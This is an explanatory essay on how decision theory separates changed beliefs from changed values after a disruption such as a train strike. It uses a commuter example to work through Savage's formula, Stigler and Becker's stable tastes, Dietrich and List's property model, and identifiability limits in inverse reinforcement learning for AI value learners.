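# Intrinsic and instrumental preference change after a disruption

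## Two ways a preference can change after a disruption

A person's preferences can change because their beliefs or their values have changed. The difference is easy to miss after a strike, an illness, a disaster or a lockdown, when many people start choosing differently and some continue to do so once normal life resumes. Some have learned something about how to get what they already wanted, while others may have come to want different things for their own sake. Decision theory, the formal study of choice, distinguishes these two changes, and the designers of AI systems that infer people's values from behaviour have a practical reason to do the same.

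Take a commuter who travels to work by train. A strike stops the trains, she takes the bus for a few days, and when the strike ends she stays with the bus, much as some Londoners changed their routes for good after the Underground strike that Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017) studied in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*. Suppose she cares about two features of a trip, its length and how crowded the vehicle is. Her utility, a number that is higher the more she wants the trip, is

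utility = −minutes − w × crowding

Crowding is a score that rises as the vehicle fills, and w is the number of extra minutes she would accept to lower it by one. Before the strike, w is 5. The train takes 30 minutes with crowding of 4, so its utility is −30 − 20 = −50. She believes the bus takes 45 minutes with crowding of 2, which gives −45 − 10 = −55, so she takes the train.

Explanation A is that she learned the bus takes 38 minutes, not the 45 she expected, which puts it at −48, just ahead of the train. Explanation B is that the bus took 45 minutes, as she expected, but a few days away from the packed train made her mind crowds more, raising w to 8. That puts the train at −62 and the bus at −61.

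| | Train | Bus | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the strike | −50 | −55 | train |
| A: she learns that the bus takes 38 minutes | −50 | −48 | bus |
| B: w rises from 5 to 8 | −62 | −61 | bus |

Both explanations predict that she takes the bus, so someone who sees only which vehicle she boards each morning cannot tell them apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that a utility scale of this kind has no natural zero or unit, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The train's fall from −50 to −62 therefore does not mean that she is now twelve points worse off. Explanation B changes the rate at which she trades crowding against time, so that one point of crowding, which used to be worth five minutes to her, is now worth eight.

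### The terms

In the example, the commuter's terminal values, the things she values for their own sake, are short trips and uncrowded ones, traded off at the rate w. She may want short trips only for the extra time at home, but the chain of reasons has to stop somewhere. In *Preference Change*, an introduction to the subject for philosophers, Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) use the stopping point as a test. A person pressed repeatedly to justify her preferences eventually answers that she just likes one thing more than another, and a preference is fundamental if none of her other preferences, together with her beliefs, justifies it.

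Her preference for the train over the bus fails that test, since she can justify it by citing time and crowds. It is a derived preference, which means it follows from her terminal values together with her beliefs about what each option leads to. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of someone who has to pick one of two lottery tickets. She wants a winning ticket throughout, but she is indifferent between the two until she learns that the left-hand one is the winner, and then she strongly prefers it.

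An instrumental revision is a change in derived preferences caused by changed beliefs about means, while terminal values stay the same. The lottery ticket and explanation A are both examples. An intrinsic revision is a change in the terminal values themselves, as in explanation B. It usually changes derived preferences too, which is why the commuter ends up on the bus under both explanations. The strike is the disruption, meaning an event that breaks a person's usual circumstances or routine and is followed by different choices. An event can be a disruption whichever kind of revision took place, or even if neither did.

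Terminology varies between authors. Strohmaier and Messerli use the terms "fundamental" and "derived" preferences and note that others prefer "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", while economists distinguish endogenous from exogenous preference change. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, also use "fundamental" and "derived", and they point out that the standard theory of rational choice allows only one of the two changes. In that theory, a person may reorder her actions when she learns about their likely outcomes, but she never reorders the fully specified outcomes.

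Dietrich and List think this is too narrow. In one of their examples, a person who has suffered from gallstones may start choosing food by whether it is healthy and stop caring whether it tastes rich. They describe this as a change in which properties of food motivate her. That is plausible, but she has presumably also learned what a rich meal can do to her, and that knowledge alone would lead to much the same diet.

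### Savage's formula

The standard way to separate beliefs from values in a single calculation comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who published it in 1954. Savage described a decision with three ingredients. Acts are the things a person can do. States are the ways the world might be that she cannot control and may be unsure about. Consequences are what she ends up with when a given act meets a given state, and many later authors call them outcomes. The expected utility of an act f is then

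U(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s)), summed over all states s

Here f(s) is the consequence of doing f when the state is s, u is her utility for that consequence, and P(s) is how probable she thinks the state is. Savage's rational agent picks the act with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes consequences as the target of desire and states as the target of belief. So u represents all her values and P represents all her uncertainty.

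The commuter's acts are taking the train and taking the bus. Two states are enough for the example.

| | The bus takes 38 minutes | The bus takes 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the train | 30 minutes, crowding 4 | 30 minutes, crowding 4 |
| Take the bus | 38 minutes, crowding 2 | 45 minutes, crowding 2 |

Let p be the probability she gives to the faster bus. Then

U(train) = −30 − 4w

U(bus) = p(−38 − 2w) + (1 − p)(−45 − 2w) = −45 + 7p − 2w

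and the bus comes out ahead whenever 7p + 2w is greater than 15. Before the strike p is close to 0 and w is 5, so the left-hand side is about 10 and she takes the train. Explanation A moves p to about 1 and leaves w alone, for a total of about 17. Explanation B leaves p near 0 and moves w to 8, for a total of about 16. With w fixed at 5, she switches once she is more than about 71 percent confident in the faster bus. With p fixed at 0, she switches once w passes 7.5.

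So A is a change in the probabilities and B is a change in the utilities. Strohmaier and Messerli draw the line in the same place. In Savage's theory, they write, a preference over acts can change through a new utility function over consequences or through Bayesian updating, the rule that a person's new degrees of belief should equal her old ones conditional on what she has just learned. (That rule is also why p has to start near zero and cannot start at zero exactly. No amount of evidence lifts a probability of zero, and a commuter who was certain of the 45 minutes could not learn otherwise from any number of quick rides.)

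An intrinsic revision can change the strength of a preference without reversing it. The commuter liked short trips and disliked crowds both before and after w rose, but the dislike changed in strength. In an umbrella example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, rain has a probability of 0.6, and the utilities are 5 for staying dry with an umbrella to carry, 0 for getting wet, and 10 for staying dry with free hands. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the three utilities become 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same ranking, but leaving the umbrella is now the better choice, with an expected utility of 4.4 against 4 for taking it. A new forecast could also change the choice. With the original utilities, cutting the chance of rain to 0.4 raises the expected utility of leaving the umbrella to 6. Seeing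 someone walk without an umbrella therefore doesn't indicate whether she now minds getting wet less or has read a better forecast.

The neat split between P and u depends on describing the problem properly, and Encyclopedia.com's entry *Decision Theory* lists the conditions for this. Each consequence must be detailed enough to settle everything the person intrinsically cares about, and its value must not depend on the act or state that produced it. Acts and states must have value only as means to consequences. The person must also not believe that she can influence which state obtains.

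It is easy to break these conditions by accident. Suppose an analyst records the commuter's consequences simply as "got to work by train" and "got to work by bus". The analyst can then record her discovery about the 38 minutes only as a change in the utility of getting to work by bus, which makes an instrumental revision look intrinsic. Or suppose the commuter enjoys the bus ride itself, perhaps because she likes looking out of the window. Then the act has a value of its own, and the analyst must add an entry for that value to the consequences before the formula applies.

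### What a value learner has to get right

A value learner is an AI system that infers what a person values from her choices, ratings or other behaviour and acts on the result. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes one established method, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes someone's actions and tries to infer the reward function she is optimising. The reward function is the value learner's numerical model of terminal values, and it scores each state or step for its own sake. Here, unlike in Savage's usage, a "state" is the situation a person is in at a given moment, such as standing at the bus stop.

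The value function is easily confused with the reward function because their names are similar. It gives the total future reward that a person expects from a state, so it depends on her beliefs as well as her terminal values. Standing at the bus stop earns the commuter no reward in itself, but before the strike its value to her is −55 because that is the reward she expects from the ride. Under Explanation A, this value rises to −48 while the reward function stays the same. Under Explanation B, the reward function changes, which lowers the value to −61.

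De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, treats the value of an outcome to a person as the sum of its intrinsic value and its instrumental value, which comes from the difference she thinks it makes to the chances of other things she values. His example is a woman who gets a flu shot. If having the flu is 100 points worse for her than not having it, and she thinks the shot cuts her risk from 20 percent to 5 percent, the shot is worth 15 points to her even though she doesn't value being vaccinated for its own sake. If she came to believe she was immune anyway, the shot would lose those 15 points of value, but she would dislike the flu as much as before.

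A single choice rarely shows whether an intrinsic or an instrumental preference produced it. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine an AI assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. To be useful, the assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

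The two explanations of the commuter's choice lead to different predictions in situations the value learner has not seen yet, because a model of her terminal values applies wherever she goes, while a belief about one bus route applies only to that route. Suppose she asks the system to book her a trip to the airport. An express takes 20 minutes with crowding of 5, a slower train takes 38 minutes with crowding of 2, and both times are known. With w at 5 the express is better, at −45 against −48. With w at 8 the slower train is better, at −54 against −60. If she only learned that her bus is quick, but the system records a new aversion to crowds, it will book the wrong train and may also steer her away from busy restaurants she would have liked. If the aversion is real but the system records it as a fact about the bus, it will keep booking her on the express. The harm from each mistake depends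 on the case, but in both the system attributes a correct observation to the wrong cause.

Common methods make assumptions that fit the commuter's situation poorly. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person acts approximately optimally, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues object that people are often still learning how to get what they want while the system collects its data. The commuter's policy, the rule that takes her from situations to actions, also changed under both explanations. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, object that standard techniques tend to assume that a person's policy stays the same over time.

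Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add that existing alignment techniques represent a person's preferences with one static reward function. Their own framework is more realistic because it lets the reward function vary with the person's "cognitive state". But that state combines preferences, beliefs and emotions, so a commuter who has learned about the bus and a commuter who has come to hate crowds would both be described as having moved to a new state. The framework therefore does not distinguish instrumental from intrinsic preference change, though this may not matter for its original purpose, which was to ask which of a person's changing evaluations an AI system should serve.

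Telling the two kinds of change apart is a problem of identification, that is, of whether a given kind of data, even in unlimited amounts, could single out one explanation among its rivals. Formal argument can settle part of this by working out which combinations of beliefs and values would produce the same choices. In laboratory experiments, the experimenter knows what changed because she changed it. Field behaviour after strikes and lockdowns is closer to the commuter's situation, but researchers don't know the cause in advance. Researchers have also measured people's attitudes to risk around disasters and financial crises, and have collected self-reports of what people value before and after an upheaval. Learning methods have also been tested on simulated people, where the programmer can compare the reward function the method infers with the true one she wrote.

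## Whether every change fits one of the two kinds

Some economists would reject explanation B without looking at the commuter's case. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed treating tastes as stable over time and much the same in everyone. When behaviour changes, they want economists to keep looking for a change in prices or incomes that explains it, rather than stop at "her tastes changed". The title is Latin for "there is no disputing about tastes", which people usually take to mean that no further reasons can be given. Stigler and Becker instead compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone.

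### Constant tastes and growing skill

Prices in this theory include much more than money. People use goods, time and skill to produce the things they care about, which Stigler and Becker call commodities, and the price of a commodity is what it costs a person to produce one more unit. Their main example starts from the economist Alfred Marshall's remark that the more good music someone hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker answer that the commodity here is music appreciation, M, which a listener produces according to

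M = M(t, S)

where t is the time she gives to music and S is her skill as a listener, built up from training and earlier listening. An hour yields more appreciation as S grows. Her utility function, U(M, Z), in which Z stands for everything else, stays the same throughout.

Suppose a novice needs an hour of listening to get one unit of music appreciation, and takes three units a week. A year later she needs only half an hour per unit. If she then takes eight units, she listens for four hours a week instead of three, and her friends will think she has grown fonder of music. If she takes only five, her listening falls to two and a half hours, although she gets more out of music than before. Whether exposure increases her listening hours therefore depends on how strongly her demand for appreciation responds to the time each unit takes, which economists can try to estimate separately.

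The listener's skill is neither a belief nor a terminal value, so her case differs a little from explanation A. The commuter was wrong about the bus, but the listener was right, as a novice, that an hour of music would do little for her. The hour does more for her now because she has become more skilled. Once she notices this, her new preference follows from her old terminal values and her updated beliefs about means, so the revision is instrumental. A disruption can also build skill. After a week of practice, the commuter may be able to read on a moving bus, which makes the same 45 minutes less of a waste.

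A change that constant tastes could explain may still be a change in tastes. Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis has no direct proof and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. They apply it even to heroin, arguing that users produce a commodity called euphoria, that past use makes euphoria harder to produce, and that heroin use grows because users want almost as much euphoria as before. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that heroin interferes with the nervous system, where preferences presumably reside, so it would be surprising if the drug left every fundamental preference unchanged. They think the same may hold for pregnancy and growing up. Their reply has less force for a bus ride, which has no comparable physical effect, so it seems reasonable to look first for new information or skill in that case.

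The philosopher Richard Bradley (2009), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, asks how far fixed tastes can go as a general explanation of behaviour. He compares three models:

- In classical conditioning, a person's preferences change only because she gains information. This fits a commuter who times her ride at 38 minutes.
- In Jeffrey conditioning, her prior beliefs can shift too. She might come away from a few untimed rides merely more confident that the bus is quick, without having learned any single fact for certain.
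- In generalised conditioning, her fundamental desires can also change, which leaves room for explanation B.

Only generalised conditioning allows tastes to change. Bradley, whom Strohmaier and Messerli quote, objects that insisting on fixed tastes may require assumptions about a person's beliefs that are just as ad hoc as an assumed change of taste, and no better constrained by evidence.

### Properties that come to matter

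Dietrich and List (2011), in *A model of non-informational preference change*, object that experiences and psychological changes can alter preferences without teaching anyone anything. In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List develop the idea in terms of properties. A person choosing between options focuses on some of their properties and ignores the rest. The set she focuses on is her motivational state, M. She also has a weighing relation, ≥, which ranks combinations of properties and doesn't change. Her preferences in state M then follow the rule

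x ≽_M y if and only if {P in M : x has P} ≥ {P in M : y has P}

She likes x at least as much as y when the properties of x she is focusing on weigh at least as much as those of y.

Let F be the property of being fast and R the property of being roomy. The train has only F, the bus has only R, and the commuter has always known this. Suppose her weighing relation is {F, R} > {R} > {F} > ∅, where ∅ is the empty set.

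| Motivational state M | What counts for the train | What counts for the bus | Her preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| {F} | F | nothing | train |
| {R} | nothing | R | bus |
| {F, R} | F | R | bus |
| ∅ | nothing | nothing | indifferent |

If the strike moves her from {F} to {F, R}, she switches to the bus without learning anything about either route. If room later stops mattering to her, she goes back to the train.

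This may not be an intrinsic revision. The commuter's preferences between fully described trips have changed, but her weighing relation has not. Dietrich and List accept that one could treat the weighing relation as a stable, more fundamental preference over the options as she perceives them, and suggest that psychology may have to decide between the two readings. The answer seems to depend on what she would have said before the strike. If she would have agreed that a roomy trip is better but had never thought about it, the strike redirected her attention, and the weighing relation better represents her terminal values. If she would have been indifferent, she now values something she didn't value before.

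A model like this can explain too much, since almost any switch in preference could be attributed to a new property coming to matter. Dietrich and List answer that the model becomes testable when combined with assumptions about which observable contexts bring which properties to mind, or about how many properties a person can attend to. For example, if a person never focuses on more than three properties, her preferences can sort the options into at most eight levels.

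### Where the line falls

Savage's formula can separate the two kinds of revision because it has one utility function for consequences and a second, expected utility, for acts, which follows from the first together with the probabilities. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, first published in 1965, has no such division. Its basic elements are propositions, and a single desirability function covers all of them. The desirability of "I take the bus" is

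V(bus) = P(38 minutes, given bus) × V(bus and 38 minutes) + P(45 minutes, given bus) × V(bus and 45 minutes)

This looks much like Savage's calculation, but "the bus takes 38 minutes" now has a desirability too, which many authors interpret as how welcome the news would be. In Savage's theory, the bus taking 38 minutes is a state, and the commuter has no preferences over states. Jeffrey's theory is therefore more flexible, but nothing in the mathematics marks some desirabilities as the source of the others. Bradley restores the distinction by taking the desirabilities of complete possible worlds as fundamental, because the desirabilities of all other propositions are averages over worlds. Tastes then stay fixed as long as a person ranks the worlds in the same order.

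Nobody could store a ranking of every possible world, so Strohmaier and Messerli instead look in the person's mind for the line between fundamental preferences and the rest. Under their criterion, her other preferences and beliefs must not justify a fundamental preference, and they also must not ground it, meaning determine it without causing it. In the lottery example, she wants the winning ticket and believes it is the left one, and together these ground and justify her preference for the left ticket.

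Information can bring about an intrinsic revision. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine an outgoing person who loses her liking for company after learning from a letter that someone she loved has died. The news caused the change without giving her a reason to prefer being alone. So the fact that someone learned something during the strike does not by itself show that the revision was instrumental.

Bradley doubts that people have any fundamental preferences, since even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that without fundamental preferences, a person's reasons for her preferences would have to go round in a circle or continue forever, and that people do seem to have brute tastes, such as liking the smell of old books. This is a fairly convincing case that fundamental preferences exist, but finding out which ones they are is harder,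 because people can be wrong about their own reasons. Strohmaier and Messerli assume that the preferences that justify a given preference also ground it, an assumption they call optimistic.

An analyst can also move the line by redescribing the outcomes. Recording too little makes learning look like a change of values, as happened with "got to work by bus". Adding detail can have the opposite effect. Suppose the commuter's utility is

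utility = −minutes − stress, where stress = k × crowding

In explanation B, her dislike of crowding rose from 5 to 8. An analyst could instead say that she has always given stress the same weight and has learned that k is 8, not 5. The totals are still −62 for the train and −61 for the bus, but the change now counts as instrumental rather than intrinsic.

Dietrich and List doubt that learning can explain every change, because genuine learning has to follow certain rules. The commuter must already have been aware that crowds might be that stressful and given the possibility some probability. Learning also tends to narrow down the possibilities, so it can't easily explain why someone switches back and forth as her surroundings change. And if all changes came from information, people would have no reason to restrict their own future choices. Dietrich and List mention a man fighting alcohol addiction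 who stays out of a bar because he expects to want the wine once inside, though he doesn't expect to learn anything about it. Such behavior counts against a purely informational account, whereas a single switch from train to bus is compatible with almost any account.

### Liking something after trying it

Suppose the commuter boards the bus and finds she enjoys looking out of the window. Economists call this preference discovery. She may have always valued pleasant trips and learned that this is one, or she may have gained a new terminal value. The criterion alone doesn't show which happened. If she says she just likes the view, the preference looks fundamental, and Strohmaier and Messerli count gaining a fundamental preference as a change. If she says she likes it because it makes the trip pleasant, the preference is derived.

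Learning seems the better description if she enjoys the first ride, particularly if she had wondered beforehand whether she would. A liking that grows over fifty rides could come from a new taste or from the kind of skill that Stigler and Becker describe. Surprise alone does little to distinguish learning from a change in taste. In Cohen and Axelrod's 1984 model, which Strohmaier and Messerli summarise, people revise their preferences when an action turns out better or worse than they expected, but a mistaken belief would also produce a gap between expectation and experience.

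How we describe the change affects how she should look back on her years on the train. If she learned something, she would probably have enjoyed the bus all along, and not trying it was a mistake by her own standards. If she acquired a new value, she made no mistake, and the strike changed what she wants.

### Being changed by an experience

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul separates learning what an experience is like from being changed by it. Tasting an unfamiliar fruit mostly teaches a person what it tastes like. Having a child also teaches a person what the experience is like, but it may change what they care about too. Learning what an experience is like belongs with preference discovery, though it is harder because the person could hardly have imagined the experience in advance. A change in what the person cares about as a result of the experience is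 an intrinsic revision.

Parenthood plausibly causes both kinds of change. The argument about the nervous system gives some support to a change in terminal values, but it is based on biology and doesn't measure anyone's preferences. More direct evidence would come from changes in choices where the parent had learned nothing new that was relevant. If a new mother gives up motorcycling because she now knows how much her child depends on her, new beliefs may be enough to explain it. If she also starts to care about the welfare of strangers' children, whose situation she already understood, her terminal values have more likely changed.

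The difference can reverse a decision. Strohmaier and Messerli describe Anne, who now prefers travelling to settling down with a child but may later prefer settling down. They use her to explain the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that a person take a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves. In their illustration, settling down is worth 2 to past Anne, 1 to present Anne and 2 to future Anne, while travelling is worth 1, 2 and 1. With weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, settling down scores 1.4 and travelling scores 1.6, so she should travel.

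That calculation treats future Anne as someone with different values, whose wishes count for only part of the total. Suppose instead that she has the same values as present Anne and simply knows what having a child is like. Her estimate of what Anne already wants is then better informed, so there is no reason for present Anne's wishes to outweigh hers, and Anne should settle down.

### Means that become ends

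A man starts walking to work because his doctor recommends exercise. Years later he learns that the walk does nothing for his health, but he keeps walking. We would expect him to stop if he still valued the walk only as a means. If he has no other purpose in mind and isn't just following a routine, it is natural to say that he has come to value the walk for itself, which is an intrinsic revision.

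The change is easy to miss while both reasons are in place. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of a citizen who prefers democracy both for its own sake and because she thinks it is better at fighting corruption. We could say she has one preference that would survive without the belief about corruption, or two preferences with the same content. Strohmaier and Messerli don't think the choice matters much, and for a disruption it probably doesn't. Either way, the test is whether the preference remains once the belief is gone.

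The American philosopher John Dewey argued that people revise their ends in light of the means. On his view, people decide whether an end is worth wanting partly by finding out what it requires, rather than starting with a finished list of ends and then looking for ways to achieve them. This challenges the division into two kinds, because the same discovery about means seems to change beliefs and values at once. It also violates Savage's rule that the value of a consequence must not depend on the act that produced it.

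Part of Dewey's point fits the division. Someone who wants a promotion and then learns that it means working every weekend may give it up because of the weekend work, while wanting the promotion itself as much as before. That revision is instrumental. But she may also find that she no longer wants the promotion even with free weekends, which is an intrinsic revision caused by information, like the one that followed the letter. Asking what she would choose if the means had no drawbacks separates the two cases, at least in principle. An observer who mistakes the first case for the second will not offer her the promotion when it no longer requires weekend work.

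Dewey's view is more troubling if it means that no end has value apart from the means to it, because the question about free weekends would then have no settled answer. Strohmaier and Messerli offer a fallback for anyone who denies fundamental preferences, which is to ask whether a change in her whole network of attitudes began with a desire or with a belief. This keeps something close to the distinction but gives up the idea of a fixed set of terminal values.

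### Habit

Stigler and Becker explain habit as a way of saving on the cost of decisions. Their shopper buys one unit of a good in each period and can either compare sellers every time or stay with the last one she chose. If comparing costs C, the price she found is p, and that price gets worse at a rate δ with each purchase, the best number of purchases between comparisons is about

r = √(2C / (δ × p))

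Suppose the commuter's usual trip takes the equivalent of 50 minutes of her time, comparing routes properly would take 45 minutes, and her route gets 0.2 percent worse, or 0.1 minutes, with each trip. She should then reconsider every √(90 / 0.1) = 30 trips and otherwise take the same route without thinking. If comparing routes took four times as long, she should wait 60 trips. A strike makes her try the bus anyway, so she can make the next comparison early with little extra effort.

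This kind of habit doesn't require a third category, because it follows from beliefs about the time and effort that deciding takes, with tastes held constant. This explanation also suggests that most temporary disruptions should have no lasting effect, since Stigler and Becker argue that it is rarely worthwhile to replace knowledge and skills because of a passing change. A commuter who learned nothing useful from the strike would be expected to go back to the train.

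But suppose she keeps taking the bus even though she still believes it takes 45 minutes and she doesn't mind crowds any more than before. By her own reckoning the train is better, at −50 against −55. Remembering this takes her no effort, so saving the effort of deciding doesn't explain why she stays with the bus. Neither her beliefs about the routes nor her terminal values have changed. The better explanation is habit, a third kind of explanation: she walks to the bus stop because she has been walking there.

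Whether her preferences changed depends on what a preference is. Many economists accept the theory of revealed preference, on which always choosing the bus when the train is available amounts to preferring the bus. Strohmaier and Messerli take preferences to be mental states that normally cause choices, and on that view she can still prefer the train while riding the bus. Their view suits this case better because it allows for someone acting against her own ranking. It also means that the two-way division covers changes of preference but not every change of behaviour.

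An observer who interprets the habit as a change in her intrinsic preferences has to give her a w above 7.5, and would then book her on the slow train to the airport. An observer who interprets it as learning will conclude that she believes the bus is faster, and may tell her neighbours so. If it is only a habit, she is likely to return to the train once something makes her reconsider, such as a new bus stop or a friend asking why she takes the bus.

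## What choices alone can and cannot reveal

A single morning's choice could reflect habit, learning or changed values, and a longer record may not settle which. Even a complete list of how a person would choose between every pair of acts fits many combinations of beliefs and values, which can be proved in a few lines of algebra.

### Trading probability against utility

Savage's formula uses the same utility function in every state. People's circumstances are often less tidy: ten spare minutes are worth more to the commuter on a day when her child is ill. So let u(x, s) be her utility for consequence x when the state is s. Her expected utility for an act f becomes

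U(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s), s), summed over all states s

Now pick any positive number a(s) for each state. Multiply each probability by its number, and divide by the total N = Σ a(s) × P(s) so that the new probabilities still add up to one. Then divide the utilities in each state by the same number:

P′(s) = a(s) × P(s) / N

u′(x, s) = u(x, s) / a(s)

Multiplying P′ by u′ cancels a(s) and leaves P(s) × u(x, s) / N. So for every act

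U′(f) = U(f) / N

N is positive and the same for all acts, so U′ ranks them in the same order as U. Someone with beliefs P and utilities u makes the same choices as someone with beliefs P′ and utilities u′.

Suppose the commuter thinks her train has a 40 percent chance of a delay, which would mean a loss of 10 for her. Her expected loss is 0.4 × 10 = 4, the same as if she thought a delay was 20 percent likely and would mean a loss of 20. She can avoid the delay by leaving early, which would mean a loss of 3.

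| | Gain from leaving early if the train is late | Gain if it is on time | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay is 40 percent likely and costs 10 | 7 | −3 | 0.4 × 7 − 0.6 × 3 = 1 |
| Delay is 20 percent likely and costs 20 | 14 | −2.25 | 0.2 × 14 − 0.8 × 2.25 = 1 |

In the bottom row, everything counts double when the train is late, including the downside of leaving early, and three-quarters as much when it is on time. The proof depends on this scaling applying to everything, because if only the delay became worse and a minute kept its usual value, a side bet could distinguish the rows. A promise of 10 free minutes whenever the train is late would be worth 4 to someone who thinks a delay 40 percent likely, and 2 to someone who thinks it 20 percent likely.

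Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs*, attributes the algebra to the economist Edi Karni, who has used it in several papers. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, built a theory on Savage's framework in which utility depends on events and the probabilities are not unique. The game theorist Robert Aumann had already raised the problem in letters to Savage, who admitted that it was serious but added, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along".

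The result means that every instrumental revision after a disruption has a counterpart in which only utilities change. Suppose the commuter's probability p for the 38-minute bus rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Her choices would be the same if p had stayed at 0.1 but everything that happens to her had come to count nine times as much if the bus is fast and one-ninth as much if it is slow. No choice among acts can separate explanation A from this counterpart, although suitable choices can separate A from explanation B, in which she minds crowds more however long the bus takes. This is hardly a worry for a commute, because the true running time of a bus should not affect how much she values a quiet train.

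Choices alone can fail to separate what a person believes from what she values, and this is a bigger worry after an illness or a disaster, which can change what everything else is worth to her. In an example from *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022), a woman's husband is paralysed, and she privately gives him a 10 percent chance of recovering within a year. An insurer offers her a policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, and she will pay at most $10,000 for it. An analyst who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her either way will conclude that she thinks recovery is 90 percent likely. But she will pay so little because money is worth 81 times as much to her if he is well enough to enjoy it with her. Paying her for an accurate forecast doesn't help, because under a standard scoring rule, which pays more the closer the forecast is to what happens,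 she would do best to report a 90 percent chance of recovery.

Choices sometimes show that utility depends on the state. Baccelli describes a husband whose wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. If he would become more cautious with money after her death, his bets on the operation are inconsistent with each other, and Savage's conditions fail. But if he would enjoy everything half as much, his bets look consistent, even though they imply that her survival is twice as likely as her death when he thinks the odds are even.

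Savage answered by describing the consequences more fully, so that "$50 and the operation has failed" differs from "$50 and the operation has succeeded". Baccelli objects that this creates impossible acts, such as one that yields "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even when the operation fails. The analyst also has to decide which outcomes count as the same across states, and according to *State-Dependent Utilities*, different ways of deciding this can lead to different "unique" probabilities and utilities.

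The rival combinations all predict the same choices among acts, so some early decision theorists thought none of this mattered. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) agrees that it doesn't matter for predicting the wife's insurance choices. But Tsakas imagines an employer who will extend the husband's contract only if his chance of recovery is above 80 percent, and who relies on the wife's opinion. The employer needs her actual belief, and using the 90 percent would lead to the wrong decision. A value learner is in a similar position whenever it acts for someone in circumstances their past choices didn't cover.

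### Rewards now and rewards later

When choices have effects over several steps, the observer also has to separate what a person values now from what she expects later. In inverse reinforcement learning, where a "state" is again the situation a person is in, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus what she expects to follow:

Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × v(s′), summed over all next states s′

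Here f is the reward function, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, v is the value function, and γ is a number below one that discounts the future. Her choices show which actions have a higher Q, but not how much of Q comes from f and how much from v.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove how much this leaves open. They consider a person who takes better actions more often but takes every action sometimes, with λ setting how random she is. The observer knows T, γ, λ and her exact policy π, meaning how often she takes each action in each state. Now choose any value function v whatsoever. The reward function

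f(s, a) = λ × log π(a | s) − γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × v(s′) + v(s)

then produces the observed policy, with v as its value function. With 10 states and 3 actions in each, there are 30 rewards to find. The frequencies of the actions in a state must add up to one, so the policy supplies only 20 independent numbers. The missing 10 are the values of v.

A wrong choice of v can fit every past trip and still give wrong predictions when circumstances change. Under explanation A, the commuter values standing at the bus stop at −48 and standing at the station at −50, because of the rides that follow. An observer could instead assign a reward of −48 to the walk to the stop, −50 to the walk to the station, and zero to both rides. Cao and colleagues note that many methods implicitly do something like this by treating the person as if she ignored the future. Suppose the commuter learns that roadworks have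 lengthened the bus ride to 60 minutes. Under her true reward function, the stop is now worth −70 and the station still −50, so she goes to the station. The observer's substitute still predicts that she will go to the stop.

Other mistakes about rewards are harmless. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that if you assign any "potential" Φ(s) to each state and add γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor, optimal behaviour stays the same in every environment. Without discounting, this is like giving the commuter 5 points whenever she arrives at the bus stop and taking them away when she leaves, so the total for any trip through the stop doesn't change.

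Economists have studied the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice, which covers repeated decisions with lasting effects. John Rust's 1987 model, for example, examined when to replace a bus engine. Rust later showed that data on such choices cannot determine both payoffs and the discount factor without further assumptions. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002) showed that an analyst must fix in advance the discount factor, the distribution of random influences on choice, and the present and future payoffs of one reference option.

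### Values and ways of deciding

These results assume that the observer knows how the person turns her beliefs and values into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They call the link between values and behaviour a planner, p, which turns a reward function R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes a person's biases and mistakes as well as her good sense. Some planner connects any reward function to any policy, because one can always choose a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward function is.

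So the behaviour of the commuter who takes the bus fits several accounts of her values perfectly. She might be indifferent to everything, she might value whatever she does for its own sake, or she might always do what she values least.

A preference for simple explanations does not rule out these silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function together. By that measure, the silly explanations are about as simple as any that fit, because a few extra lines of code turn the policy itself into any of them. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function in a sensible explanation also adds very little length, so we cannot use simplicity to tell a person's values from their opposite.

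A sensible explanation needs more detail, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate and why the effect is weaker for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this detail makes it longer than the silly explanations. Their results also depend on using a "reasonable" programming language.

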